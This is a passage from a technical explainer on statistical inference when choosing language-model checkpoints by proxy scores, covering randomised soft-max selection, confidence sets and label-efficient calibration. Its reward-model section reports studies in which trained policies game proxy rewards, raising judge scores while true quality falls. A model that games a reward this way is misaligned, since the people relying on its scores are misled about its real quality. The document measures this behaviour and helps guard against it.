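At the true mean, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The 95% interval contains every m for which F(m) is between 0.025 and 0.975. It has exact conditional coverage if the scores are normal with known covariances. The corrected point estimate is the value of m at which the mean of the same density equals the observed score.

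If the checkpoints share some of their errors, a different score for J would imply different scores for the others too. The calculation then shifts each other checkpoint's score, per unit change in u, by its covariance with J's score divided by the variance of J's score. It also recalculates D at each u. The whole calculation is a single numerical integral, which Bakshi and colleagues evaluate on a grid of 500 points.

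The conditional interval for the argmax is a limiting case. As β goes to infinity, w_J jumps from 0 to 1 at the runner-up's score, and f becomes the truncated normal distribution described earlier. This jump makes the interval so long after a narrow win. With a soft-max draw, the probability rises gradually, and the chosen checkpoint's score can fall on either side of the runner-up's.

If the errors are independent and β is fixed in advance, the interval extends at most 1.96 + b standard errors below the score and at most 1.96 above it. This is because the probability w_J(u) never grows faster than exp(β × u), so selection can shift the score's distribution upward by at most b standard errors. The table shows examples, in points, for two checkpoints and 500 prompts when the draw picks the leader.

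| Lead | Soft-max draw, b = 1: below the score | Above | Argmax: below the score | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 92 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 4.0 |

To get the shorter interval, the developer has to accept that the draw will pass over a checkpoint with a one-point lead 39% of the time. A sharper draw passes over the leader less often but allows longer intervals. At b = 3 the interval can extend up to 11 points below the score, compared with 8.2 for the hybrid interval, but unlike the hybrid interval it has conditional coverage.

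### Scores that are only approximately normal

Average scores are not exactly normal, and the developer has to estimate their covariances. Bakshi and colleagues prove that, among repetitions in which the draw picks a given checkpoint, the distribution of F at the true mean still approaches uniform as n grows. The theorem assumes a fixed number of candidates and statistics that behave like averages of independent, light-tailed contributions. Average scores on a bounded scale qualify unless one checkpoint's average is an exact linear combination of the others', as happens when two checkpoints are identical.

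Earlier results of this kind limited how improbable the selection could be. This theorem has no such limit, so it covers even checkpoints that the draw rarely picks. It also holds when b stays constant as n grows, unlike the argument for the ordinary interval.

### Results in simulations

Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of data, keeping three winners and setting q = 1 each time. In each case they set the gap between the third-best and fourth-best candidates to either 0.3 or 2 standard errors. They compared their intervals with conditional intervals for the usual top three, chosen without a random draw. The table shows how much longer the intervals for the usual top three were.

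| Data | Gap of 0.3 standard errors | Gap of 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, 20 candidates | 452.5% | 98.9% |
| Success or failure, 10 treatments with 100 subjects each | 70.3% | 18.5% |
| Ranked competitors, 10 players | 101.5% | 29.6% |
| Importance of 10 features in a prediction problem | 254.0% | 133.5% |

The ranked-competitors example most resembles a common way of comparing language models, in which a judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a draw. Each pair of players met ten times, and a statistical model (Bradley–Terry–Davidson) estimated every player's strength from the wins, losses and draws. The non-randomised intervals were about twice as long as the randomised ones when the third and fourth players were nearly equal, and 30% longer when those players were well separated.

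All the methods reached about 95% marginal coverage. The new intervals were no longer than those from the zoom correction, which guarantees only marginal coverage. They were similar in length to, or shorter than, those from splitting the data in half. Splitting also made the selection much worse, while the random draw lowered the observed score only slightly.

The very large advantage for normal scores comes partly from how that test was designed. One candidate outside the true top three had ten times the variance of the most precise candidates, so it often reached the observed top three by luck. The comparison also leaves out the hybrid interval, which avoids extreme lengths. The results therefore show a clear improvement over the ordinary conditional interval, but not over every method that keeps the argmax.

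*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* supports the same conclusion for normal scores with means near zero, where all the candidates are nearly tied. In this case, it describes the classical estimator as extremely biased and finds that the estimators with the lowest error rates are randomised.

### Why the developer may draw only once

Both the ordinary interval at a small b and the conditional interval assume that the developer deploys the first checkpoint drawn. A random draw will sometimes pick a checkpoint with a visibly lower score, and the developer may be tempted to draw again. A developer who redraws until the top scorer comes up has selected by argmax, however small β was. The ordinary interval is then as unreliable as after any argmax selection, and the conditional interval also fails because w_J is no longer the probability of selecting J.

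If the developer records every draw, the stability approach can account for a limited number of them. Zrnic and Jordan show that the stability levels of separate selections add up, even if the final choice is an arbitrary function of all the results. Five draws at b = 0.1 have a combined η of 3.2, the same as one draw at b = 0.5, and require a half-width of 3.29 standard errors, so the developer would have done better to take the argmax with a Bonferroni interval. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* reaches a similar conclusion for mutual information, which also accumulates with each step until the analyst uses up a budget set in advance.

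Trying several values of β and keeping the most convenient result causes the same problem. The developer should fix β, or the rule that calculates it, before looking at the scores. Publishing the random seed in advance would let others check that there was only one draw.

### Soft-max comparisons that produce a set of checkpoints

Soft-max weights can also help to identify the best checkpoint without deciding at random which one to deploy. Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, use them to construct a set of candidates that may be the best. They look for the smallest mean, as with prediction errors. For scores that should be high, the method tests each checkpoint r as follows:

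1. Calculate the leave-one-out soft-max average from the previous section, using only r's rivals.
2. Subtract r's own average score.
3. Keep r in the set unless the difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

The method compares r with a single weighted average of the other checkpoints. The mean of that average can never exceed the best mean, so if r is the best, the expected difference is zero or less. Smoothing can therefore only make the method more conservative, as it did for the lower bound in the previous section. A small β lowers the mean of the weighted average and makes the set larger. At β = 0, the method only tests whether r is clearly worse than the average of the others.

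Comparing each checkpoint directly with its highest-scoring rival would exclude checkpoints too often. If 20 checkpoints are tied and their errors are independent, an ordinary one-sided test against the highest-scoring of the other 19 would exclude each one about a third of the time instead of 5%. As with the lower bound, the normal approximation requires both leaving prompts out and soft-max weighting.

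Zhang, Lee and Lei prove that, in large samples, the set contains any given best checkpoint with at least 95% probability, even if many checkpoints are tied. As before, the scores must be bounded and β must grow more slowly than √n. CRAN's *Package {argminCS}* documents an R package that uses this method by default.

The theorem requires that no weighted combination of the candidates' scores has a variance close to zero. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla point out that this may fail when the candidates are highly correlated, as models trained on the same data often are. This is a concern for checkpoints from the same training run, since two neighbouring checkpoints may give almost the same answers to every prompt.

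Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, add that the method needs careful tuning. In some of their experiments it excluded the best candidate too often, and in others it had little power to exclude inferior ones. Their alternative uses half of the prompts to find the strongest rival to r and the other half for an ordinary one-sided test between the two. It doesn't require choosing β, and it remains valid under strong correlation and for any number of candidates. A variant picks the rival whose lead over r is largest relative to the noise in that lead. This suits similar checkpoints because the noise in their difference is small.

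They also distinguish three guarantees that such a set can have. The 95% probability can apply to containing at least one of the best checkpoints, to containing each of them separately, or to containing all of them at once. Their main method and that of Zhang, Lee and Lei both provide the second guarantee. If 20 checkpoints are tied for best, each one is in the set 95% of the time, but the set may contain all 20 much less often.

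None of these sets gives an interval for performance. The tests use only differences between checkpoints, so adding ten points to every score would leave the set unchanged. Even if only one checkpoint remains, the developer still has to measure its performance.

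## Reward-model error that more prompts do not remove

Most of the calculations so far assumed that each checkpoint's mean proxy score, m, equals its true performance, θ. When the two differ, an interval computed from proxy scores alone covers only m, and selection favours checkpoints with a large reward-model error, m − θ.

### How much of the winner's lead is error

Suppose the developer has unlimited prompts and knows every m exactly. Across checkpoints, true performance is normal with standard deviation v. The reward-model error is also normal, with standard deviation ω, and is independent of true performance. The best prediction of θ from m is then a straight line with slope

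Cov(θ, m) / Var(m) = v² / (v² + ω²)

The covariance is v² because m is the sum of θ and an error unrelated to it. The variance is v² + ω² because the variances of independent parts add up. Argmax selection looks only at the values of m, so the same line applies to the winner:

expected lead in θ = v² / (v² + ω²) × lead in m

Both leads are measured from the average checkpoint. If v = ω, the slope is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead is reward-model error even with infinitely many prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for optimising a language model's responses.

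The table applies it to 20 checkpoints whose true performance has a standard deviation of 2.24 points.

| ω / v | Winner's lead in proxy score | Winner's lead in true performance | Share of the lead that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 3.7 points | 20% |
| 1 | 5.9 points | 3.0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 9.3 points | 1.9 points | 80% |

Larger reward-model errors raise the winning checkpoint's proxy score and lower its true performance. When ω = v, the errors average zero and sampling noise is included, the ordinary 95% interval around the top score covers the winner's true performance about 43% of the time with 500 prompts, 16% with 5,000 and 5% with 50,000. Coverage falls because more prompts narrow the interval around the wrong value, as they do the corrected intervals in earlier sections.

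If the reward model's error is the same for every checkpoint, the developer still picks the right one, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to the true reward leaves the ranking unchanged. But the interval is off by that constant.

The formula may be optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent of true performance. The slope is negative if their correlation c is below −v/ω. With errors twice as spread out as true performance, a correlation of −0.6 is enough to make the winner slightly worse, on average, than a checkpoint picked at random. This can happen when training teaches a model to exploit the reward model at the expense of real quality.

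### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with one prompt and three possible responses.

| Response | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

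In ordinary use the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. Suppose the developer uses best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 for a single response to 0.84 with n = 4, because the first response usually outscores the second. It then falls to 0.54 with n = 64, because the samples probably include the rare third response, which has the highest proxy score of the three.

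Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then optimised against these by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell.

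Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. The gain in true reward followed these formulas, with a and c fitted separately for each method:

best-of-n: d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − c × log d)

For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A larger policy barely changed the gap between proxy and true reward.

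Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because under them the regression line always slopes upward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

### Errors that grow during training

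More recent studies have tracked the two scores from checkpoint to checkpoint. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions. An AI judge rewarded each response by checking it against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger judges graded responses to 300 test prompts, and these grades were not used in training.

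In every main run, the proxy score peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation before it. But in runs with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini), the panel's score peaked in the middle of training. The weak judge's errors also became more frequent. In the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited at the first evaluation, and 65% by the end.

In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint chosen by proxy score still had a panel reward only 0.45% to 1.81% below that of the best checkpoint across three model sizes. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the smallest model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

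The loss can be much larger. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded checkpoints every 20 steps with the cheap judge used for training and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. A developer who followed the rising proxy score to the end would have lost more than 21 points.

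Yang and colleagues note that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve and could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They reduced the decline by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to seven points, but hardly changed the score of the best checkpoint. The method therefore mainly reduces the loss from choosing a late checkpoint.

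True quality can fall without rising first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 over three early checkpoints while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, so the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward was the least accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose hand-built reward gave points for searching, citing sources and following a format. The agent's training reward was 0.50 when its exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

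A stronger judge helps but may not be enough. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with one, its scores stayed close to the panel's, and the share of wrongly credited criteria did not grow. But the panel preferred the final medical checkpoint to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The rubric mostly rewarded responses for including content, and training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and much less concise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, also describes policies that got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge used to evaluate them. A developer who treats a strong judge's scores as true labels is therefore still relying on a proxy.

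### Soft-max selection among responses

Soft best-of-n applies the soft-max draw to the n responses a model generates for one prompt, rather than to checkpoints. In the example with three possible responses, ordinary best-of-64 has an average acceptability of 0.54, while soft best-of-64 with β = 30 reaches 0.86. This is because the third response scores only 0.02 more than the first, so each copy of it gets 1.8 times the weight of a copy of the first, and the first usually appears about 30 times among the 64.

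Softening the choice helps only if the highest proxy scores go with lower true quality, as they do after over-optimisation. In the normal model at the start of this section, a higher proxy score always predicts higher true performance, so softening the choice lowers expected true performance.

For a fixed set of candidates, the derivative of expected true reward with respect to β equals the covariance between true reward and proxy score under the current weights. Raising β therefore increases expected true reward as long as, among the candidates likely to be picked, those with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true reward, and decreases it once they tend to have lower true reward.

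Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this condition in an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Collect responses that have both proxy scores and true rewards.
2. Replace each proxy score by its percentile among the model's responses.
3. For a trial β, estimate the covariance between true reward and percentile under the soft-max draw.
4. Adjust β until the covariance is zero.

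They also present a theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward under best-of-n then rises until n = 2, falls until n = 7 and rises again until n is about 1,400. A developer should therefore check several values of β instead of relying on the first zero.

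Khalaf and colleagues measured how much tuning can help. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring ones. When this affected the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When over-optimisation occurred, tuning β reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall. The best setting was β = 0, which ignores the proxy, when the proxy was always at odds with the true reward.

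### Why a softer choice gives no interval for true reward

Suppose the third response in the example has a true acceptability of 1.0 instead of 0.4, and all the proxy scores stay the same. The developer sees exactly the same data, but the results are different:

| True acceptability of the third response | Best-of-64 | Soft best-of-64, β = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

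The soft choice is better in one case and worse in the other, but the proxy scores are the same in both, so any interval computed from them would be the same too. The soft choice depends less on the third response, so its two possible results are closer together, but this comparison holds the true values of the other two responses fixed. If those are also unknown, true performance could be anywhere on the scale. HedgeTune avoids the problem only because it uses true rewards, and it returns a value of β, not an interval.

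Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study the regret of soft best-of-n, which is the gap between its expected true reward and that of the best possible policy. With unlimited samples and rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound is

regret ≤ E(β) × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + log(C_true)/β

E(β) measures the reward model's error and grows with β, from the root-mean-square error at β = 0 to the largest error on any response as β goes to infinity. C_true is one divided by the chance that the original model produces a truly best response, and C_proxy is the same for a response with the highest proxy score. A larger β increases the bound's first term and reduces its second, so an intermediate value can give a smaller bound than the argmax. If the reward model has no error, the argmax has the smaller bound.

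The bound cannot serve as a confidence interval, because the developer does not know E(β) or C_true. Even if both were known, the bound may be too loose to use. If the model produces each kind of top response once in 1,000 attempts, the two square roots add up to 63. A typical reward-model error of 0.02 then makes the first term larger than 1, the largest possible regret.

Aminian and colleagues tested the idea with a small language model, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and an AI judge as the true standard. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. The improvement was small, since the harmlessness scores stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 for every β. Using a strong reward model raised the scores much more.

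A developer with an unreliable reward model could also use true labels to find which proxy scores to trust. In their work on reward-model reliability, Chen and colleagues rank responses by proxy score and measure the average true quality of the top 1%, 5% or other share. If quality falls near the top, they propose choosing from the share with the highest average. GPT-4 labels cost them about $200 for 100 prompts with 256 responses each.

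### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Another approach keeps the argmax but lowers the scores of responses that the reward model may not understand. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this as follows:

1. Train a small network on the language model's typical responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response.
2. For a new response, measure the squared error of this prediction. A large error suggests that the response is unusual.
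3. Subtract a multiple of the squared error from the proxy score, and pick the response with the highest result.

The experiments tested the method with up to 512 responses per problem. The small network was trained only on responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512.

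| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Proxy score with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other tests. On the two harder sets, ignoring the proxy score worked best, which suggests that using the reward model did more harm than good. A developer would need true labels to discover this.

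Yu and colleagues call the penalised score a lower confidence bound, a term from reinforcement learning. The score has no coverage guarantee, because the penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how wrong its score is, and a reward model can also overrate familiar responses. When the penalty used more complex networks, which predicted the representations with about half the error of the simpler ones, final accuracy was slightly lower, probably because these networks also predicted unusual responses well.

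### A judge with a respectable correlation

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's correlation with true labels, which developers often use to check the judge, can be misleading. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each, and a GPT-5 judge that scored each response from 0 to 100. Stored reference scores served as the true labels.

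The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all responses. But picking the response with the highest judge score for each prompt captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get good responses from every model. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. In the normal model, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation among the candidates, so selection should capture 27%. The judge did somewhat worse, perhaps because it scored the two responses equally in about two thirds of comparisons. On a sample of 500 prompts, five other judges had within-prompt correlations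 from 0.23 to 0.70 and captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the gain, also close to the prediction.

When there were only two responses to choose from, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%. But with four responses and a strict accounting of cost, full pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each response separately. Rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on the captured gain.

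Choosing a checkpoint is easier in some ways, because averaging over prompts removes random judging errors. For this reason, Landesberg considers overall agreement often suitable for comparing whole models. But averaging does not remove a consistent preference for one checkpoint's style, so the relevant correlation is between m and θ across checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, that correlation is computed from only 20 pairs of values, and the developer needs true labels to estimate θ in each pair.

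## Using true labels to get an interval for true performance

A developer who can get true labels for one checkpoint can use the ordinary formula to compute a valid interval for its true performance, even if the reward model is poor and the top scores are nearly tied. Proxy scores can then reduce the number of labels needed, as long as some labels come from the chosen checkpoint.

### Fresh labels for the winner

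The simplest valid design has four steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint by its proxy score, using any rule.
2. Draw n fresh prompts at random from the prompt distribution, and generate the chosen checkpoint's responses to them.
3. Have experts rate those responses.
4. Report the average rating, plus and minus 1.96 standard errors.

As with held-out prompts, the interval covers θ_J in about 95% of repetitions, whichever checkpoint the developer chose. The argmax is fine here, and a soft-max draw would only make the choice worse. A bad reward model can still lead the developer to choose a bad checkpoint, but the interval will reflect that checkpoint's true performance. In the example with three checkpoints, the interval would be centred near B's true performance of 0.58 instead of its reported score of 0.64.

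The number of labels depends on the standard deviation of the ratings and on the half-width the developer wants:

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / half-width)²

With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a half-width of 2 points, this gives (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,401 labels. A half-width of 4 points needs about 600, and 1 point needs about 9,600. A developer who only wants a 95% lower bound 2 points below the average needs about 1,700. Ratings that vary less need fewer labels. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a half-width of 2 points needs 864.

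The guarantee applies to the checkpoint the developer chose before seeing the labels. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true performance of 0.60 and the developer wants one with an average rating of at least 0.62. The developer collects 2,401 labels for the proxy winner and, if its average falls short, moves on to the next checkpoint. The 0.62 threshold is 1.96 standard errors above the true performance, so each checkpoint passes with a probability of 2.5%, and the probability that at least one of the 20 would pass is about 40%. The interval for any checkpoint that passes lies entirely above the true performance of 0.60.

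Stopping early causes a similar problem. If the developer recalculates the interval after each of five equal batches of labels, at least one of the five intervals misses the true performance in about 14% of repetitions, so a developer who looks at the intervals to decide when to stop can't rely on 95% coverage. Labels on the prompts used for selection are also unsafe, because the resulting estimate includes a share ρ of the winner's luck.

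The developer can still use the labels to decide whether to release the checkpoint. If they commit to one checkpoint and release it only when the interval's lower end is above a required level, the chance of releasing a checkpoint whose true performance is below that level is at most 2.5%. The average ratings of the checkpoints that pass will still be somewhat too high.

### An exception for testing an update

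A developer who chose a checkpoint by its share of correct answers and then trained it further can safely reuse the selection prompts to test whether the updated version is better. Chen and Li point out that the luck that raised the original's score lowers the estimated gain, which is the update's score minus the original's.

Reusing the selection questions also saves money. The original version has already answered them, so comparing the two versions takes only one new answer per question, while a fresh question takes two. With 334 new answers, the comparison can cover all 256 selection questions and 39 fresh ones, for a total of 295. Using only fresh questions, it would cover 167.

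Their test counts the questions that only the update gets right and those that only the original gets right. It approves the update if fair coin flips would give the update a majority at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Chen and Li prove that, given which checkpoint won, the test has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the original. This holds for any correlation between the candidates.

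The proof requires the developer to fix the training recipe, data and random seed for every candidate's update before seeing the selection scores. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the developer used the selection questions to choose the update. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, not an interval for performance. In Chen and Li's two prospective experiments, reuse did not produce more accurate final models than a well-calibrated test on fresh questions with the same budget.

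### Fewer labels with the help of proxy scores

Let f be a calibrated proxy score, which is the developer's prediction of the true label from the proxy score. Calibration puts the score on the rating's scale. The chosen checkpoint answers N fresh prompts that receive only proxy scores and n more that experts also rate. The estimate is

average of f over the N prompts + average of (true label − f) over the n labelled prompts

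The first average is precise because N is large, but it includes the reward model's error. The second average estimates that error, and adding it to the first corrects for it. For checkpoint B, if f were the proxy score, the first average would be close to 0.62 and the second close to −0.04, so the estimate would be about 0.58.

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data sets with many machine predictions and few measurements. They note that survey statisticians have long used the same estimator for a mean. Its variance is

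σ_f² / N + σ_res² / n

where σ_f is the standard deviation of f, and σ_res is the standard deviation of the residual, true label minus f. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. It is valid in large samples however bad f is, provided that the labelled prompts are a random sample from the same distribution and f does not depend on either set of prompts.

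The N prompts must also be fresh. The average proxy score from the selection includes the luck that helped the checkpoint win, and the labelled prompts correct the reward model's error but not this luck. If the developer reused that score with 20 equally good checkpoints and 500 selection prompts, the estimate would still be 4.2 points too high on average.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when N is much larger than n, the number of true labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between f and the true labels. The table applies this to a half-width of 2 points and labels with a standard deviation of 0.5.

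| Correlation of f with the labels | R² | Labels needed, N = 20,000 | Labels needed, unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | about 2,210 | about 2,180 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 1,860 | about 1,800 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | about 1,300 | about 1,220 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | about 510 | about 460 |

A moderately good proxy therefore saves fewer true labels than its correlation might suggest. Chen and colleagues note that if f is the average true label at each proxy score, no other asymptotically unbiased estimator based on the same scores can have a lower variance in large samples.

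When two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their labels and the difference in their scores. With correlations like those in the earlier best-of-four study (0.47 overall, 0.27 within prompts), proxy scores would reduce the number of labels needed by about 22% for measuring one checkpoint, but only about 7% for comparing two.

An uncalibrated proxy can even increase the number of labels. If raw scores have the same standard deviation as the labels and a correlation of 0.3 with them, the residuals have 1.4 times the variance of the labels, so the developer would need 40% more labels than without the proxy. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying f by a weight λ in both averages. With λ = 0 the estimate is the ordinary average of the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. The best weight is

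λ = Cov(true label, f) / [(1 + n/N) × σ_f²]

The developer has to estimate this weight, usually from the same labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the usual formula then understates the variance, because its estimate is never higher than it would be without the proxy, even if the proxy is useless. The effect is small unless labels are scarce. With 50 labels and a useless proxy, the apparent reduction in variance averages about 2%. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that noise in the estimated weight also adds to the variance of the final estimate, and proposes using ridge regression to stabilise the weight.

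### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested a method of this kind on the benchmark mentioned earlier, with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its five policies are a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every response, and its scores served as the true labels. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

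The method, Causal Judge Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Collect true labels for a small share of the responses, for example 5%.
2. Fit a calibrator that predicts the label from the judge's score, and optionally from the length of the response. The predictions can never fall as the score (or an index combining score and length) rises.
3. Average the calibrated scores over all the prompts.
4. Add the average residual on the labelled prompts, predicting each label with a calibrator fitted without that label's group of prompts.
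5. Resample the prompts 2,000 times, refitting the calibrator each time, and use the spread of the results for the interval.

Step 4 needs separate groups because this type of calibrator's predictions have the same average as the labels it was fitted to. If the residuals were computed on those same labels, they would average exactly zero and there would be no correction.

The raw judge scores, whose intervals never contained the true value, had a typical error of 8.3 points. Calibration reduced the typical error to about 2.3 points, but coverage also depended on how Landesberg and Narayan calculated the interval:

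| Interval around the calibrated estimate | Coverage across sample sizes and label shares |
|---|---|
| Standard errors that treat the calibrator as known | 15% to 52% |
| Jackknife, which refits the calibrator without one group at a time | 70% to 89% |
| Bootstrap with the residual correction | 93% to 99% |

The first row is so low because the calibrator is uncertain. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance, so scoring more prompts would hardly have helped.

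These coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy. Landesberg and Narayan also say they assume that the labels agree with what people value.

The calibrated estimates were also better for choosing a policy. With response length included, they ranked the right policy first in 89.5% of runs, compared with 79.6% for raw scores.

### Calibration on one checkpoint and use on another

Much of the method's cost saving comes from sharing one calibrator across policies. Landesberg and Narayan put the cost of the labels needed to evaluate five policies on 5,000 prompts at $0.55, which buys about 250 labels in total at their prices. The labels come from the base policy's responses, so the estimate for any other policy is right only if the calibrator's errors average zero on that policy's responses too.

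Landesberg and Narayan test this by collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new policy and checking whether the average residual differs from zero. Three policies passed. The unhelpful policy had an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated it by 31 points on average. They report that the error did not change its place in the ranking, but they recommend withholding its performance estimate. The same test flagged GPT-4o mini's grades of its own code, which had an average residual of −0.065.

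A 31-point error is easy to detect. Suppose the calibrated score has a correlation of 0.7 with the labels, so that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.36. With 200 labels, the standard error of the average residual is 2.5 points, and a 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 7 points. With 50 labels, the error would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected. Even with 200 labels, the test would miss an error of 4 points, like B's, about 65% of the time, so passing the test does not show that the error is small enough to ignore. Whether or not the score passes, the developer can use the same 200 labels to correct the estimate, which gives an interval of about 5 points on either side.

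Calibration can fail on another checkpoint even if the judge treats every checkpoint alike. Suppose responses are either right or wrong, and the judge recognises 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Checkpoint 1 is right half the time, so 80% of its approved responses are right, and so are 20% of its rejected ones. Checkpoint 2 is right 70% of the time, and the judge approves 62% of its responses. Applying checkpoint 1's calibration to checkpoint 2 gives

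0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572

which is almost 13 points too low. An approved response is more likely to be right when it comes from a better checkpoint, and the calibrator does not allow for this. Here it reduces the real gap of 20 points to about 7.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, avoids this particular error. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right responses it approves) and its specificity (the share of wrong responses it rejects):

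true accuracy = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For checkpoint 2 this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.70, the correct value. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the difference on 9,999 pairs of responses. When positive labels made up 30% or 70% of the calibration data but 51% of the test data, their method was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than one. But when the calibration and test shares matched, their method's intervals were about nine times narrower.

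A weakness of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity may differ between checkpoints. Fiedler (2026) studied this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With Mistral Large as the judge, J on biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's responses and 0.38 for Qwen's.

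The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between Gemma and Qwen with that judge, in points, with 95% intervals.

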